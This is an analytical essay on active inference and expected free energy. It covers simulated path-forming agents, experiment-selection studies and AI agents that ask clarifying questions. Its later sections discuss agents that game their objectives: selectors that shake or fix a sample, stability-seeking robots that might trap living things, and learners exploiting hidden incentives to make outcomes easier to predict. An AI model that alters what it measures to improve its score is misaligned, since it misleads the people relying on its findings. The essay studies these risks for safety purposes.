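The agent and the world each have two counts for every square, one for "open" and one for "closed", called *concentration parameters*. The agent estimates the chance that a square is open by dividing its "open" count by the total. After each look, it adds one to the count for what it saw. The world's counts determine the actual chance that the square is open. Every visit adds one to the world's "open" count, whatever the agent saw, just as every walker flattens the grass a little. High starting counts make the agent slow to learn, or the world slow to change.

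An agent that starts with counts of 1/8 for both "open" and "closed" is 90 percent sure that a square is closed after finding it closed once. If both counts start at 2, it is only 60 percent sure. If the world starts with an "open" count of 0 and a "closed" count of 1 for a square, that square is open half the time after one visit and 80 percent of the time after four. If the "closed" count starts at 16, the square is open 6 percent of the time after one visit and 20 percent after four.

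In a world that did not change, the fast learner went straight to its target in the first trial and used its remaining moves to explore nearby. It then avoided the squares it had found closed, and found the shortest open path by the third trial. Bruineberg and colleagues attribute this exploration to the ambiguity term in expected free energy. But the agent knows where each move will take it, so the ambiguity of a square cancels against part of the risk, and the exploration comes from the novelty term. With equal starting counts, the approximation they use gives a first look at a square a value of 4 nats for the fast learner and 0.25 for the slow one. Seeing whether a square is open can provide at most 0.69 nats, so the approximation makes the fast learner much more curious than an exact calculation would.

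When they let the world change, the results depended on both settings:

| Agent | World | Behavior | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | Yielding | Learns an existing path; opens a shortcut but does not use it | Worsens sharply, then recovers |
| Fast learner | Rigid | Learns an existing path | Lowest of the four |
| Slow learner | Yielding | Carves a shortcut to the target | Falls slowly |
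| Slow learner | Rigid | Finds no open path | Stays somewhat high |

The counts explain why only the slow learner used its shortcut. In a yielding world, a square that starts closed is always closed on the agent's first visit, half the time on its second, a third of the time on its third and so on. An agent therefore sees "closed" about twice in four visits, on average. A slow learner that started with counts of 2 is still undecided about the square after those visits, so it keeps coming back, and each visit makes the square more likely to be open. The fast learner stays away after one bad experience and never discovers that the square has changed.

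The free-energy results cover 32 trials. The fast learner does best in the rigid world because what it learns there stays true. In the yielding world, its own steps keep making its model outdated. An agent that changes its surroundings without knowing it can therefore make them harder to predict, at least for a while.

### Conflicting settings

The paper gives inconsistent values for some of these settings. The world's starting counts are 1/8 or 1,024 where the paper introduces the changing world, but 1 or 16 in the captions and the later discussion of free energy. The slow learner's starting count is 2 in the captions but 4 in the discussion of free energy.

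The choice between 16 and 1,024 matters more. The agent makes 512 moves over 32 trials of 16 moves each. If the "closed" count started at 1,024, a square the agent spent every move on would be open only a third of the time by the end. If the count started at 16, a square visited just once per trial would be open two-thirds of the time by then. The result for 16 fits the paper's remark that the rigid world "never quite offers an unambiguous shortcut", so the reported results probably come from counts of 1 and 16.

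This might also explain why the main text and a caption disagree about the outcomes. The text says that the slow learner found no open path in the rigid world, but the caption says that a desire path emerged in every case except the fast learner in the rigid world. With a count of 16, a faint path would form slowly, and calling it a path would be a matter of judgment. These conflicts don't affect the shortcut carved in the yielding world, which the text and the caption both report.

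Bruineberg and colleagues also plot how the agent's beliefs and the world's counts change over time. They measured each line relative to its own final position, so the two lines end at the same point whether or not the beliefs and the world agree, and only the paths to that point are informative. When the agent and the world both change easily, the paths approach it from a similar direction, but the paths of a slow-learning agent and its world never come to share a direction.

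### A side effect or a plan

The agent's model does not include the agent's effect on the world. The agent assumes that each square has a fixed chance of being open and tries to estimate that chance. It therefore cannot choose a route in order to improve that route, and the shortcut is a side effect of repeatedly heading for the target. Bruineberg and colleagues deliberately left this effect out of the model to see whether a path would emerge from an agent that had no plan to make one.

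An agent that knew the rule would behave differently from the start. Suppose an agent will make the same trip 32 times, and one closed square blocks a shortcut. Treading on a closed square carries a penalty of one unit, and going round carries a penalty of 0.3. If the square's "closed" count starts at 1 (the yielding world), always taking the shortcut carries an average penalty of 0.13 per trip, because the square soon opens. If the count starts at 16 (the rigid world), the average is 0.56. An agent that knew this and looked far enough ahead would take the shortcut in the yielding world and go round in the rigid one from the first trip. The grid agent has the same model in both worlds, so it starts out the same way in both.

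People construct niches on purpose. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes how we work now to make our future surroundings simpler and more predictable. An active inference agent could do the same if its model included the effects of its actions and it planned several steps ahead, but the grid simulation does not test this.

The simulation also does not show that desire paths require active inference. Every visit makes a square more likely to be open, so a clockwork toy that repeatedly crossed the grid would make a path too. The environment's counts record only where the agent has been, although Bruineberg and colleagues say that the environment "infers or remembers" the agent's expectations. In *Stigmergic optimal transport* (2026), simulated agents develop efficient routes by depositing a chemical trail and responding to it locally, without any overall knowledge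 of the terrain. A path in the grass is therefore weak evidence that the people who made it were minimizing free energy.

### The crooked scientist

The grid agent kept heading for the same corner because it had preferences. In *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016) contrast a rigorous scientist with a "crooked" one to describe how preferences affect an agent's use of evidence.

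The 2016 paper argues against the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who compares the brain to a scientist testing hypotheses about the causes of its sensations. Better beliefs alone cannot reduce surprisal, so the agent has to act. A person with a temperature of 39.8 °C would not survive for long by merely coming to expect that reading. Someone falling downstairs may predict a broken neck quite accurately, but needs to treat that outcome as very unlikely and try to regain their balance.

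If the brain is a scientist, it is committed to the theory "I am alive". It decides in advance how the experiment should come out and manipulates the conditions until it gets that result. The paper calls it "a crooked and fraudulent scientist", but the only kind that can survive in a changeable world.

Comparing the brain to a fraudulent scientist is slightly unfair. The scientist reports something false, whereas a man who cools a shower that is too hot ends up with a true belief that the water is comfortable, because he has changed its temperature. A body needs to change its conditions in this way, although doing so would be a serious fault in an instrument meant to measure the shower.

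The other half of the contrast, that an agent without preferences behaves like a rigorous scientist, also needs qualification. In the 2018 paper, such an agent chooses the actions that minimize ambiguity, so it would accept the stuck valve sensor. An agent with flat preferences would instead seek information, as a scientist does.

### Agents that learn to control what they cannot predict

In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained agents whose only reward was for making their surroundings stable. One of their simulated worlds has an empty room and a busy room with moving dots. The larger version is 15 squares wide and contains five dots, but the agent sees only a 5 × 5 area around itself. It can "tag" a dot within view, which stops the dot permanently.

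Several rewards were compared, and the example of a dot that moves among four cells shows how they differ. The table gives each reward's long-run value in bits, assuming that a look always reveals where the dot is and that a dot moving at random is equally likely to be in any cell next.

| What happens to the dot | Information per look | Uncertainty at each moment | Entropy of beliefs over time | Main method's reward |
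|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random, agent never looks | None | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Moves at random, agent watches | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Moves in a fixed cycle, agent watches | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Agent finds it and stops it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes information gain does best by watching a dot that moves at random, because stopping the dot would leave nothing more to learn. An agent that minimizes only its uncertainty at each moment has no reason to stop a dot it can watch. An agent has to find the dot and stop it to minimize the entropy of its beliefs over the whole episode.

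The trained agents mostly behaved this way. Those rewarded for information gain sought out the moving dots and watched them without interfering. A surprise minimizer like Berseth and colleagues' Tetris player often stayed in the empty room, because not looking at the dots kept its observations predictable. Agents trained with the main method, which aims to reduce the entropy of beliefs over time, found the dots and stopped them. An agent rewarded for empowerment looked at the dots somewhat more often than a random agent did but did not control them.

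The main method's reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will achieve the method's aim. It penalizes the divergence of the agent's current belief from its average belief so far. An agent that never looked, and always considered the four cells equally likely, would therefore score 0, the same as an agent that stopped the dot. The trained agents did not learn this strategy. A simpler version of the reward, which Rhinehart and colleagues call *niche creation*, gives −2 for never looking and 0 for stopping the dot.

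In a world based on *Doom*, where monsters approach from all sides, the niche-creation agent avoided surprises by shooting the first monsters it saw, then turning left and right over the area it had just cleared, which kept the others out of sight. By contrast, the main method's agent usually kept turning in one direction and shot monsters as they appeared.

In a third simulated environment, agents could stop a bouncing box. The main method's agent usually froze the box. An agent rewarded for both niche creation and information gain tended to trap the box against a wall, where it kept bouncing back and forth over a short distance. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that the remaining movement gave this agent a little more information.

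The agents' reward depends on how stable the world becomes, so training strengthens actions that stabilize it, and this control is not just a side effect, as the grid agent's path was. The agents also relied on a separate exploring agent, which collected data to train their model and was rewarded for visiting places where several copies of that model made different predictions. Without a model that represents moving objects even when they are out of sight, an agent has little reason to look for them. The reward is not expected free energy, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent minimizing G would stop the dots. With flat preferences and exact inference, such an agent would generally prefer to keep watching them.

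Rhinehart and colleagues note that an information-seeking agent might still change the world by causing chaotic events that it only partly understands, because these give it more to learn than standing still would. They are more concerned about agents that seek stability. Several such robots in one place would probably learn to trap or disable each other. Without safeguards, a stability-seeking robot among living things might learn to trap or destroy them, unless it estimated that cooperation would reduce its future uncertainty more.

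## Experiments chosen by expected free energy

A system that chooses experiments usually studies something on someone else's behalf, unlike the agents that stopped moving dots or wore paths across a grid, which had to live in the worlds they changed. Three recent projects use expected free energy (G), or rules derived from it, to choose what to observe. Friston and colleagues simulated an agent that has to discover the rule of a game. Gautheron and colleagues chose trivia questions for volunteers. Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, studied AI agents that can ask for information before they act.

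| Task | What is unknown | What the system chooses | Preferences | Looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-ball game | The balls' colors and the rule | Where to look and what to guess | None until it settles on a rule | One move, then two |
| Ability test | A person's knowledge and each question's difficulty | The next question and when to stop | None | One question |
| Search for a revealing question | How well two groups answer each question | The next question | Questions that separate the groups | One question |
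| Twenty Questions | A hidden item | Which attribute to ask about | None | Left to the language model |
| Product description | The style a user wants | Which detail to ask about and when to stop | Useful answers, few tokens | One question |
| Choice of prompt | Which prompt works best | Which prompt to test next | Accuracy, few tokens | One test |

In all six tasks, the system's model assumes that asking or looking leaves the unknown as it was.

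### A game with three balls

Each trial of Friston and colleagues' game has three balls, each red, green or blue. The agent can look at only one ball at a time. It can also guess a color and then learn whether it was correct. If the center ball is green, the answer is green. If the center ball is red, the answer is the color of the left ball, and if it is blue, the color of the right ball. A trial lasts five moves. The colors change at random between trials, but the rule stays the same.

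The agent knows everything about the game except the rule, for which it has 81 candidates. Each candidate makes one ball the cue and specifies, for each color the cue might have, which ball gives the answer. If the answer could instead depend on the colors of all three balls, there would be 7.6 trillion candidates, and identifying one would take about 43 bits. With the designers' restriction, it takes just over 6.

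Friston and colleagues count 79 different rules among the 81 candidates, but there are 75. Nine candidates make the same ball the answer whatever the cue, and these amount to only three different rules, with three copies of each. If one of those three rules were true, its copies would share the probability and the agent could never become sure of any one copy, but the true rule in these games has no copies.

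The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It gives the 81 candidates equal probability and averages them into one table, which contains the chance that each guess is correct for each arrangement of balls.
2. It scores every available move by the information it expects to gain about the balls' colors, the entries in the table and the rule. For the rule, it temporarily adds the predicted observation to the table and works out how far the probabilities of the candidates would shift.
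3. It makes a move and adds the result to the table. If it has not seen a ball, it spreads the result over the colors that the ball might have.
4. It recalculates the probability of each candidate from the table, using the shortcut of Bayesian model reduction.
5. It repeats this until the log odds of the leading candidate against all the others pass 16 nats. It then replaces the table with that candidate, starts to prefer correct guesses and plans two moves ahead.

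The agent calculates the information about the rule only for its next move, because looking further ahead would mean updating the table for every imagined future.

The flat preferences in the early trials are essential. Once the agent has settled on a rule, a correct guess is worth 2 nats, a wrong one −6, and not guessing 0. Feedback on a guess can provide at most 0.69 nats of information. If the agent had these preferences from the start and always made the move with the best one-step score, it would guess only when it was more than two-thirds sure of being right. Before it knows anything about the rule, it can be that sure only if all three balls have the same color, and then it would learn nothing about the rule from guessing. The agent would therefore never learn the rule.

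With flat preferences, it found the right rule in 63 of 64 simulated games. The quickest discoveries took nine trials, the most common time was about 14, and some took more than 40. (One caption gives the length of a game as 32 trials, but these times imply that games could last 64.)

Friston and colleagues then replayed the games without the information terms for the table and the rule. The mean time to discovery rose from 19.4 trials to 28.5, and the average score (correct guesses minus wrong ones) fell from 150 to 89.2. An agent with no information terms at all acted at random, and in about half the games it failed to find the rule within 64 trials.

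This is good evidence that choosing informative moves saves trials in this game. It is weaker evidence that the term for the rule, which is the new part of the method, helps, because Friston and colleagues removed it together with the term for the table in the comparison over 64 games. They removed it alone in one illustrative game. In that game, the full agent settled on the right rule at trial 18, while the agent without the new term was still undecided between two rules after 32 trials.

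In the remaining game, the agent settled on a wrong rule at trial six. With the threshold at nine million to one, errors should be far rarer than one in 64 games, so the agent must have badly overestimated the odds that its rule was right. Its approximations, such as the way it fills in balls it has not seen, may be the cause. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that a high threshold does not rule out jumping to conclusions.

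### Questions for volunteers

Gautheron and colleagues ran two live experiments with the same 200 online volunteers. In one, the program used as few trivia questions as possible to estimate how much each person knew. It started with no information about how hard its 15 questions were. In its model, the chance of a correct answer depends on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. The chance is 50 percent if the two are equal and 12 percent if the difficulty exceeds the ability by two units.

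After each answer, the program updated its estimates and asked the question with the highest expected information gain. It stopped when the expected gain from every question was below 0.04 nats, which roughly means that no answer would narrow the estimate by more than 4 percent. Preferences were flat, so this was ordinary Bayesian experimental design.

The volunteers answered 9.9 questions on average instead of 15. To find out what the shorter test lost, Gautheron and colleagues simulated it on the recorded answers of people who had answered all 15. The simulated test used 9.6 questions on average and kept 96 percent of the information about each person's ability. The same number of randomly chosen questions kept less information. Early participants had to answer nearly all the questions, because the program was still learning which ones were hard. Later participants probably got more accurate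 results, which would be unfair if the results had consequences.

In the other experiment, the program looked for the question that best separates people with a college education from people without one. Each volunteer answered five questions about American history. The preferences favored correct answers from people with a college education and wrong answers from people without one, with a strength of 0.1. In effect, these preferences gave each question a value of 0.1 nats times the difference between the two groups' success rates.

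A question that 80 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other answer correctly therefore scores 0.03 nats more than a question that both groups answer equally well. After about 15 answers from a group, asking it the same question again yields less than 0.03 nats of information. At around that point, the program starts to drop the question that both groups answer equally well in favor of the one that distinguishes them.

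Gautheron and colleagues tested this method in 300 simulated runs on recorded answers from another 200 people. It identified the best question up to three times as often as a design that asked every question equally often. It also performed about as well as two established methods, and sometimes better, depending on the strength of the preferences. In further simulations with two groups of participants, it outperformed both methods when that strength was well chosen. However, neither of those methods used participants' group membership, so the advantage may come from using that information rather than from G.

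Preferences can also represent inconvenience. Gautheron and colleagues added a penalty for questions likely to take more than 20 seconds and estimated that this saved 0.6 seconds per question, with an equally large margin of error.

### What an AI agent should ask

Someone who asks an AI agent for a product description may not say whether it should be a paragraph or a list. The agent can guess, or it can use time and tokens (the units of text that language models process) to find out. Dutta and colleagues treat asking a clarifying question, searching documents or testing a prompt as an experiment on the task. The agent should run the experiment only if it is worth more than the time and tokens it uses.

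The main test is a version of Twenty Questions in which a language model has to identify an item from a table by asking about one attribute at a time. Some tables contain 25 or 100 places, cars or animals with yes-or-no attributes. Others contain up to 300 invented objects with attributes such as color and shape. The answers are always true, so the remaining uncertainty is easy to calculate exactly. In one table, 9 of the 25 places are not coastal, so asking whether the hidden place is coastal provides 0.94 bits of information on average. With flat preferences, G favors the question that provides the most information on average, although that question is not always the best first step in a longer plan.

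Dutta and colleagues therefore compared seven language models with a planner that works out the smallest possible average number of questions. All the models narrowed down the candidates steadily but asked more questions than the planner. The models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The tested models chose their questions without calculating G, so the test measures a weakness that the method might correct but does not show whether it would.

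The product-description test does use a rule for choosing questions. The user wants one of two tones, one of two lengths and one of two formats, and the agent can ask about each. The first question takes 24 tokens, the second 48 and the third 72. GPT-4o then writes the description, and a program checks its length and format and whether it includes three required phrases, but not its tone.

Each answer provides 1 bit, so information alone doesn't favor asking about format before tone. Dutta and colleagues multiplied the information by a weight of 1 for format, 0.6 for length and 0.25 for tone, then divided the result by the number of tokens each question uses. Format scores 0.042 per token, length 0.013 and tone 0.003. The stopping threshold is 0.01, so the agent asks about format and length and then stops.

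The agent's descriptions passed the check on 9 of 24 new tasks, compared with 1 when it asked no questions, and average token use rose from about 112 to 219. The agent had learned both style choices that the checker tests, so better questions could not have prevented the 15 failures. The success also depended on weights that reflected what the checker would look at.

In the last test, the agent had up to 400 multiple-choice science questions with which to find the best of six prompts. Under one rule, it sought information about which prompt was best. Under another, it sought an immediate improvement in the best estimate. The rule that Dutta and colleagues call expected free energy combined these aims, shifting from information to immediate improvement as testing went on. Unlike G, it therefore did not give information a fixed weight relative to success. The agent often learned most in the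 early trials under the combined rule and the pure information rule, while under the immediate-improvement rule it left some prompts almost untested.

Dutta and colleagues present active inference as compatible with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learners can receive a bonus for gaining information, and an active inference agent can use reinforcement learning to find its policy. If we treat the logarithm of the preferences as a reward and add information gain to it, the two objectives can match. Dutta and colleagues value active inference because it keeps explicit beliefs about the task and treats asking a question as an action like any other.

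Their general formula differs from G because it adds a penalty for ambiguity to the extrinsic cost before subtracting the information gain. The penalty makes no difference when answers contain no noise, but it would in the valve example. If the agent is already 90 percent sure that the valve is open and has flat preferences, the working sensor scores 1.258 bits and the stuck one scores 1 bit. The agent would choose the stuck sensor because its score is lower, whereas under G it would choose the working one.

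They also prove a simpler rule for agents that have to make a final decision. The agent should ask a question when it expects the answer to reduce the loss from that decision by more than the penalty for asking. This is ordinary decision theory and needs no separate reward for information. If only the checker's verdict mattered, a question about tone would be worth nothing under this rule, even though its answer provides 1 bit of information.

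### What preferences add to Bayesian design, and what they cost

The ability test, Twenty Questions and the early trials of the three-ball game all have flat preferences. Their results therefore support Lindley's criterion at least as much as they support active inference. The preference term matters in the other tasks, where some facts are more useful than others or some experiments are expensive.

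In the search for a revealing question, the program spreads its questions almost evenly if its preferences are very weak, according to Gautheron and colleagues. Most of its advantage over the even design therefore probably comes from the preferences, which stop it from measuring useless questions ever more precisely. A Bayesian selector could also avoid this by seeking information about which question is best instead of about every success rate, much as one of Dutta and colleagues' rules did with prompts.

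Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Curiosity*, put both approaches into one formula:

score = β × information gain − expected penalty

Here a higher score is better, and β sets how much penalty each nat of information can offset. Without the penalty, the rule is Bayesian experimental design. Without the information gain, it includes standard rules for finding the best option, such as expected improvement. In a search for drug candidates, the combined rule found an average of 9.75 new families of active molecules, compared with 2.00 for a greedy search. In environmental monitoring, it reduced the risk of a bad decision by up to 39 percent compared with greedy sampling. Neither comparison shows how the combined rule would perform against one based only on information gain.

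A preference can also make a selector avoid the most informative experiment. Suppose a chemist's gentle test yields 0.02 nats with a penalty of 0.2, while a harsh test yields 0.5 nats with a penalty of 1. Lindley's criterion favors the harsh test. With β at 1, the exchange rate in G, the gentle test scores −0.18 and the harsh one −0.5, so the selector chooses the gentle test and gets a twenty-fifth of the information. It switches to the harsh test only if β is above about 1.67.

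In *Curiosity is Knowledge*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) prove that a selector's beliefs will converge on the truth if β is large enough and certain other conditions hold. At every step, the information from at least one available experiment, weighted by β, must be at least as large as that experiment's penalty. In the chemist's case, β must be at least 2. The requirement becomes stricter as the selector learns, because the information shrinks while the penalty may not. If the harsh test eventually provided only 0.1 nats, β would have to be at least 10. Below the required value, the selector may still find the truth, but it could also keep repeating tests with low penalties that teach it little.

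The proof works only if wrong hypotheses predict a larger penalty, on average, than the true one. With flat preferences, all hypotheses predict the same penalty, and the number of experiments needed to guarantee convergence becomes infinite. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a selector that seeks only information, as in Bayesian design, will learn the truth, though it may well do so.

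A large β also has drawbacks. It raises the proof's upper bound on the number of experiments the selector needs, and a companion theorem's upper bound on the total loss from poor outcomes. The bound on loss also grows with each experiment in which the designer's penalty doesn't match what actually matters.

### Tests with fixed answers

None of these studies tested whether a selector changes what it studies. In the three-ball game and in Dutta and colleagues' tests, nothing the system does can change the rule, the hidden item, the user's wishes or the accuracy of a prompt. Dutta and colleagues say their tests left out some features of real conversations, including preferences that change.

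Gautheron and colleagues' volunteers might get tired, or one question might remind them of the answer to another. The model treats a person's ability as constant, and the simulations could not reveal these effects because they used recorded answers, which stay the same whatever order the program asks the questions in. Halfway through the live experiments, Gautheron and colleagues checked the model's predictions against how often people answered correctly. For example, people should get about 20 percent of answers right when the model gives them a 20 percent chance. The match was good overall. This check could detect a change that made people harder to predict, but it could miss one that made them easier to predict.

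*Active Digital Twins via Active Inference* (2025) applies expected free energy to monitoring and maintaining engineering structures, where repairs are meant to change the structure that the sensors measure. In an experiment meant only to measure, researchers would have to check separately for unwanted changes, for instance by comparing the subject afterwards with a similar one that had not interacted with the selector. Counting questions, trials or tokens cannot replace this check, because a selector that made its subject simpler could need fewer of them and appear more efficient.

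## Would an experiment selector gain by changing what it studies?

A selector gains by changing what it studies only if the change improves its score, so the answer depends on what the score measures. No published experiment appears to have tested whether an information-seeking selector alters a real sample when it can. The evidence consists of simulations of related agents and proofs about objectives, so any conclusion about laboratories must be inferred from these.

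### Shake, fix or leave alone

Suppose a chemist has a sample that is in state 0 with probability 0.9 and otherwise in state 1. A test reports the state correctly 90 percent of the time. The selector has three options:

- test the sample as it is;
- shake it, which makes the two states equally likely whatever the state was before, and then test it;
- fix it in state 0 with a chemical treatment, and then test it.

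The scores below are in bits.

| Objective | Test as is | Shake and test | Fix and test | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain about the final state (higher is better) | 0.211 | 0.531 | 0 | Shake |
| Residual uncertainty about the final state (lower is better) | 0.258 | 0.469 | 0 | Fix |
| Expected free energy, flat preferences (lower is better) | 0.789 | 0.469 | 1 | Shake |
| Expected free energy, reading "0" preferred at 0.99 (lower is better) | 0.997 | 2.798 | 0.677 | Fix |
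| Information gain about the original state (higher is better) | 0.211 | 0 | 0 | Test as is |

The rankings follow from Bayes' rule, so they are proven for any selector whose model matches this description. We only infer that a real machine would act on them, because it might choose partly at random or estimate the scores badly.

A gain maximizer shakes the sample because this creates uncertainty for the test to remove. Shaking raises the chemist's uncertainty from 0.469 bits to 1 bit, and the test then removes 0.531 bits. The chemist ends up as unsure about the sample as at the start, and can no longer find out what state it was in before the shaking. An uncertainty minimizer puts the sample in a known state and gets a perfect score, although the chemist then learns nothing from the test.

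In simulations by Rhinehart and colleagues, agents with a reward related to low uncertainty stopped the moving dots, while agents rewarded for information gain only watched them. This supports the claim about fixing. The dots already moved at random, so the simulations don't show whether an agent would create randomness to have something to learn.

### A fixed fact or an alterable state

The selector cannot change what state the sample was in this morning. If that state is the target, the uncertainty before the test is 0.469 bits for all three options. Residual uncertainty is this amount minus the gain, so the option with the highest gain also leaves the least uncertainty. The choice between maximizing gain and minimizing residual uncertainty therefore matters only when the selector can alter its target. This argument is also a proof, and it applies to physical constants and laws of nature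 too.

Expected free energy (G) usually combines both kinds of target. In Friston and colleagues' 2025 formula, salience is the expected information gain about the *next* state, which the agent's action helps determine. The other information terms concern the model's parameters and structure, which the action doesn't change. Because the formula adds these terms together, a selector that used it could shake a sample just to gain information about the sample's next state, even if shaking revealed nothing about the chemistry.

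A designer could remove salience, but the three-ball agent might then have no reason to look at a ball. It calculated its information about the rule only one move ahead, and looking without guessing reveals nothing about the rule. Defining salience by the state *before* the action would probably work better, because the agent would still have a reason to look but none to shake.

A fixed target doesn't stop the selector from destroying the sample. If dissolving the sample allowed a 99 percent accurate test of its original state, the information gain would be 0.413 bits instead of 0.211, and the selector would dissolve it. If the chemist needed the sample afterwards, or if the subject were a patient, the designer would have to account for the damage in the objective or rule out such tests.

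Altering a sample is often right. A chemist has to shake a substance, for example, to learn how it responds to shaking. The selector in the example goes wrong because it answers a question about a shaken or treated sample when the chemist asked about the original one.

### Preferring a particular result

A strong preference for one reading can outweigh a well-chosen target. Suppose the selector seeks information about the original state but gives the reading "0" a preference of 0.99. The three options then score 0.997, 3.329 and 0.677, and the selector still fixes the sample because that option has the lowest score. Fixing provides no information, but it lowers the chance of reading "1" from 18 to 10 percent.

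The selector's choice depends on how strongly it prefers "0" to "1". If the target is the final state, it shakes the sample when the preference is below 2 to 1, tests the sample as it is between 2 to 1 and about 6.2 to 1, and fixes the sample above that. If the target is the original state, it tests the sample as it is for any preference for "0" up to about 6.2 to 1.

A designer might instead have the selector prefer the results it predicts, but its choice then depends on which predictions are used. For the untouched sample, the selector predicts "0" 82 percent of the time. If it prefers readings in exactly that proportion, testing the sample as it is has zero risk and a G of 0.469, compared with 0.505 for fixing and 0.849 for shaking. But suppose it prefers the readings predicted by its favored hypothesis, "the sample is in state 0", which predicts "0" 90 percent of the time. Fixing then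 scores 0.469 and testing the sample as it is scores 0.512, so the selector fixes the sample and makes its hypothesis true, much like Bruineberg and colleagues' "crooked scientist".

### One move or several

If shaking and testing are separate moves, a selector that plans only one move ahead tests the sample, because testing yields 0.211 bits and shaking alone yields none. A selector that plans two moves ahead shakes first, because shaking and then testing yields 0.531 bits about the final state, while testing twice yields 0.331. It can keep repeating both moves and gain 0.531 bits each time, whereas an untouched sample can never provide more than 0.469 bits in total.

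Short-sighted planning is a weak safeguard, though, because even a one-move planner will choose "shake and test" if a laboratory robot offers it as a single procedure.

Looking ahead can also improve an honest selector. Suppose the target is the original state and cleaning the sensor would make it 99 percent accurate. Cleaning and then testing yields 0.413 bits, more than two tests with the dirty sensor. A one-move planner would never clean the sensor, because cleaning reveals nothing by itself.

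### Why a Bayesian cannot expect to convince itself

Someone might worry that a selector would choose experiments that push its beliefs towards a convenient answer. For a fixed fact, a correct Bayesian cannot expect to do this. If θ is the fact and y the result of an experiment,

average over y of p(θ | y) = p(θ)

Multiplying each posterior by the probability of its result gives the joint probability of θ and that result, and summing these over all results gives the prior. The expected posterior therefore equals the prior, a property called *conservation of expected evidence*.

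In the example, the untouched sample gives the reading "0" 82 percent of the time, which raises the probability that the sample was in state 0 from 90 to 98.8 percent. The reading "1" comes up 18 percent of the time and lowers that probability to 50 percent. Weighted by how often each reading occurs, the two results average 90 percent, the same as before the test.

With the clean sensor, the possible beliefs are 99.9 and 8.3 percent, but their average, weighted by probability, is still 90 percent. A better instrument spreads the possible beliefs further apart without changing that average, so a selector can expect to gain by improving its instruments and conditions, even though it cannot expect to push its belief in a chosen direction.

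If the selector put a sticker reading "0" over the sensor's display, it would know that the display was no longer informative, and its belief would stay at 90 percent. But the theorem doesn't rule out fixing the sample. This treatment raises the probability that the sample is *now* in state 0 from 90 to 100 percent, because it changes the state rather than providing evidence about it.

The average is also taken under the selector's own model, so the theorem guarantees only that the selector does not expect to mislead itself. It can still be misled. If somebody else applied the sticker without its knowledge, each reading would make the selector more confident in state 0, whatever the true state.

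### Incentives and side effects

A selector can therefore alter what it studies without having any reason to. Suppose each test warms the sample slightly, giving a sample in state 1 an even chance of dropping into state 0, and the selector's model leaves out this warming. If the sample starts in state 1, it will usually drop into state 0 within a few tests, and most of the later readings will be "0". After ten tests, the selector will typically be almost certain that the sample *started* in state 0.

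This selector has a fixed target and flat preferences, and under its own model it gains nothing from the warming. The change is a side effect, like the shortcut that Bruineberg and colleagues' agent wore across its grid. Better objectives would not prevent it, so the designer would have to include the warming in the model or compare the sample with an untested one.

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and three colleagues wrote about a related problem in machine learning, *performative prediction*, in which a prediction affects the outcome it is about. A published election forecast, for example, may change how people vote. A system whose predictions influence people can become more accurate by predicting better or by making people easier to predict.

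Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked when a learning system would take the second route. They call an incentive *present* if some behavior would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* if the system would learn that behavior given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if it would not. A system *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks has an incentive to drive away unpredictable readers, but the incentive stays hidden if training never connects its recommendations with which readers return.

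They tested this with a simple task in which a learner predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting just over 0.5 increases the average squared error by about 0.25 now and reduces it by 1 at the next step.

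Ordinary learners almost never used this trick. Krueger and colleagues then added a second layer of training, which ran many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Large groups trained this way often used the trick, although the task and the measure of error were the same.

They also tested learners that were supposed to care only about the current reward, in a game where each learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns more now, but cooperating increases the reward at the next step. In three of five runs, one standard algorithm cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time, even without the second layer of training. It had learned that its current move was usually the same as its last one. A system set to ignore the future may therefore still behave as if it cares about it.

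As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's trick mostly benefited another learner. This brought the unwanted behavior close to its original level in the simple tests, though it remained as high as 20 percent in some small groups. The remedy didn't work in a simulated news recommender.

In the recommender simulation, an incentive can add to a side effect. Seeing an article always increases a reader's interest in similar ones, so readers' interests change whatever the system's incentives are. With the second layer of training, the system became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. This extra change appeared only in systems that were more than 60 percent accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones had not learned to respond to the incentive.

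The same thing could happen in a laboratory, although this is an inference. Suppose a laboratory runs many selectors and keeps those that best predict the next reading from their samples. A selector that fixes its samples will be right 90 percent of the time, while one that tests each sample once without fixing it will be right 82 percent. The laboratory would then favor selectors that fixed samples, even if each selector's own objective rewarded only information about the original state. This would happen only if the selectors differed enough for some to start fixing samples by accident.

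### The Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a system that would choose experiments without pursuing goals in the world. One component of their *Scientist AI* generates theories to explain data, and another uses these theories to answer questions. For research, they would add a generator that is more likely to propose experiments expected to give more information about which theory is right. Humans would carry out or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data. The Scientist AI would also act as a *guardrail* that screens out dangerous or unethical proposals.

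This design includes most of the safer choices. It seeks information about theories, which are mostly fixed facts, and has no preference for particular results. If the theory concerned the sample's original state, only the honest test would provide any information. But if it concerned the final state, a generator that chose experiments in proportion to their gain would propose shaking 72 percent of the time. Whoever writes the question would therefore have to specify which time it refers to.

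The gain estimates also depend on the system's model of how experiments work. To train the estimator, Bengio and colleagues would sample an experiment, then a relevant theory, then a result the theory predicts. If all the theories left out the warming in the earlier example, the estimated gain would leave it out too.

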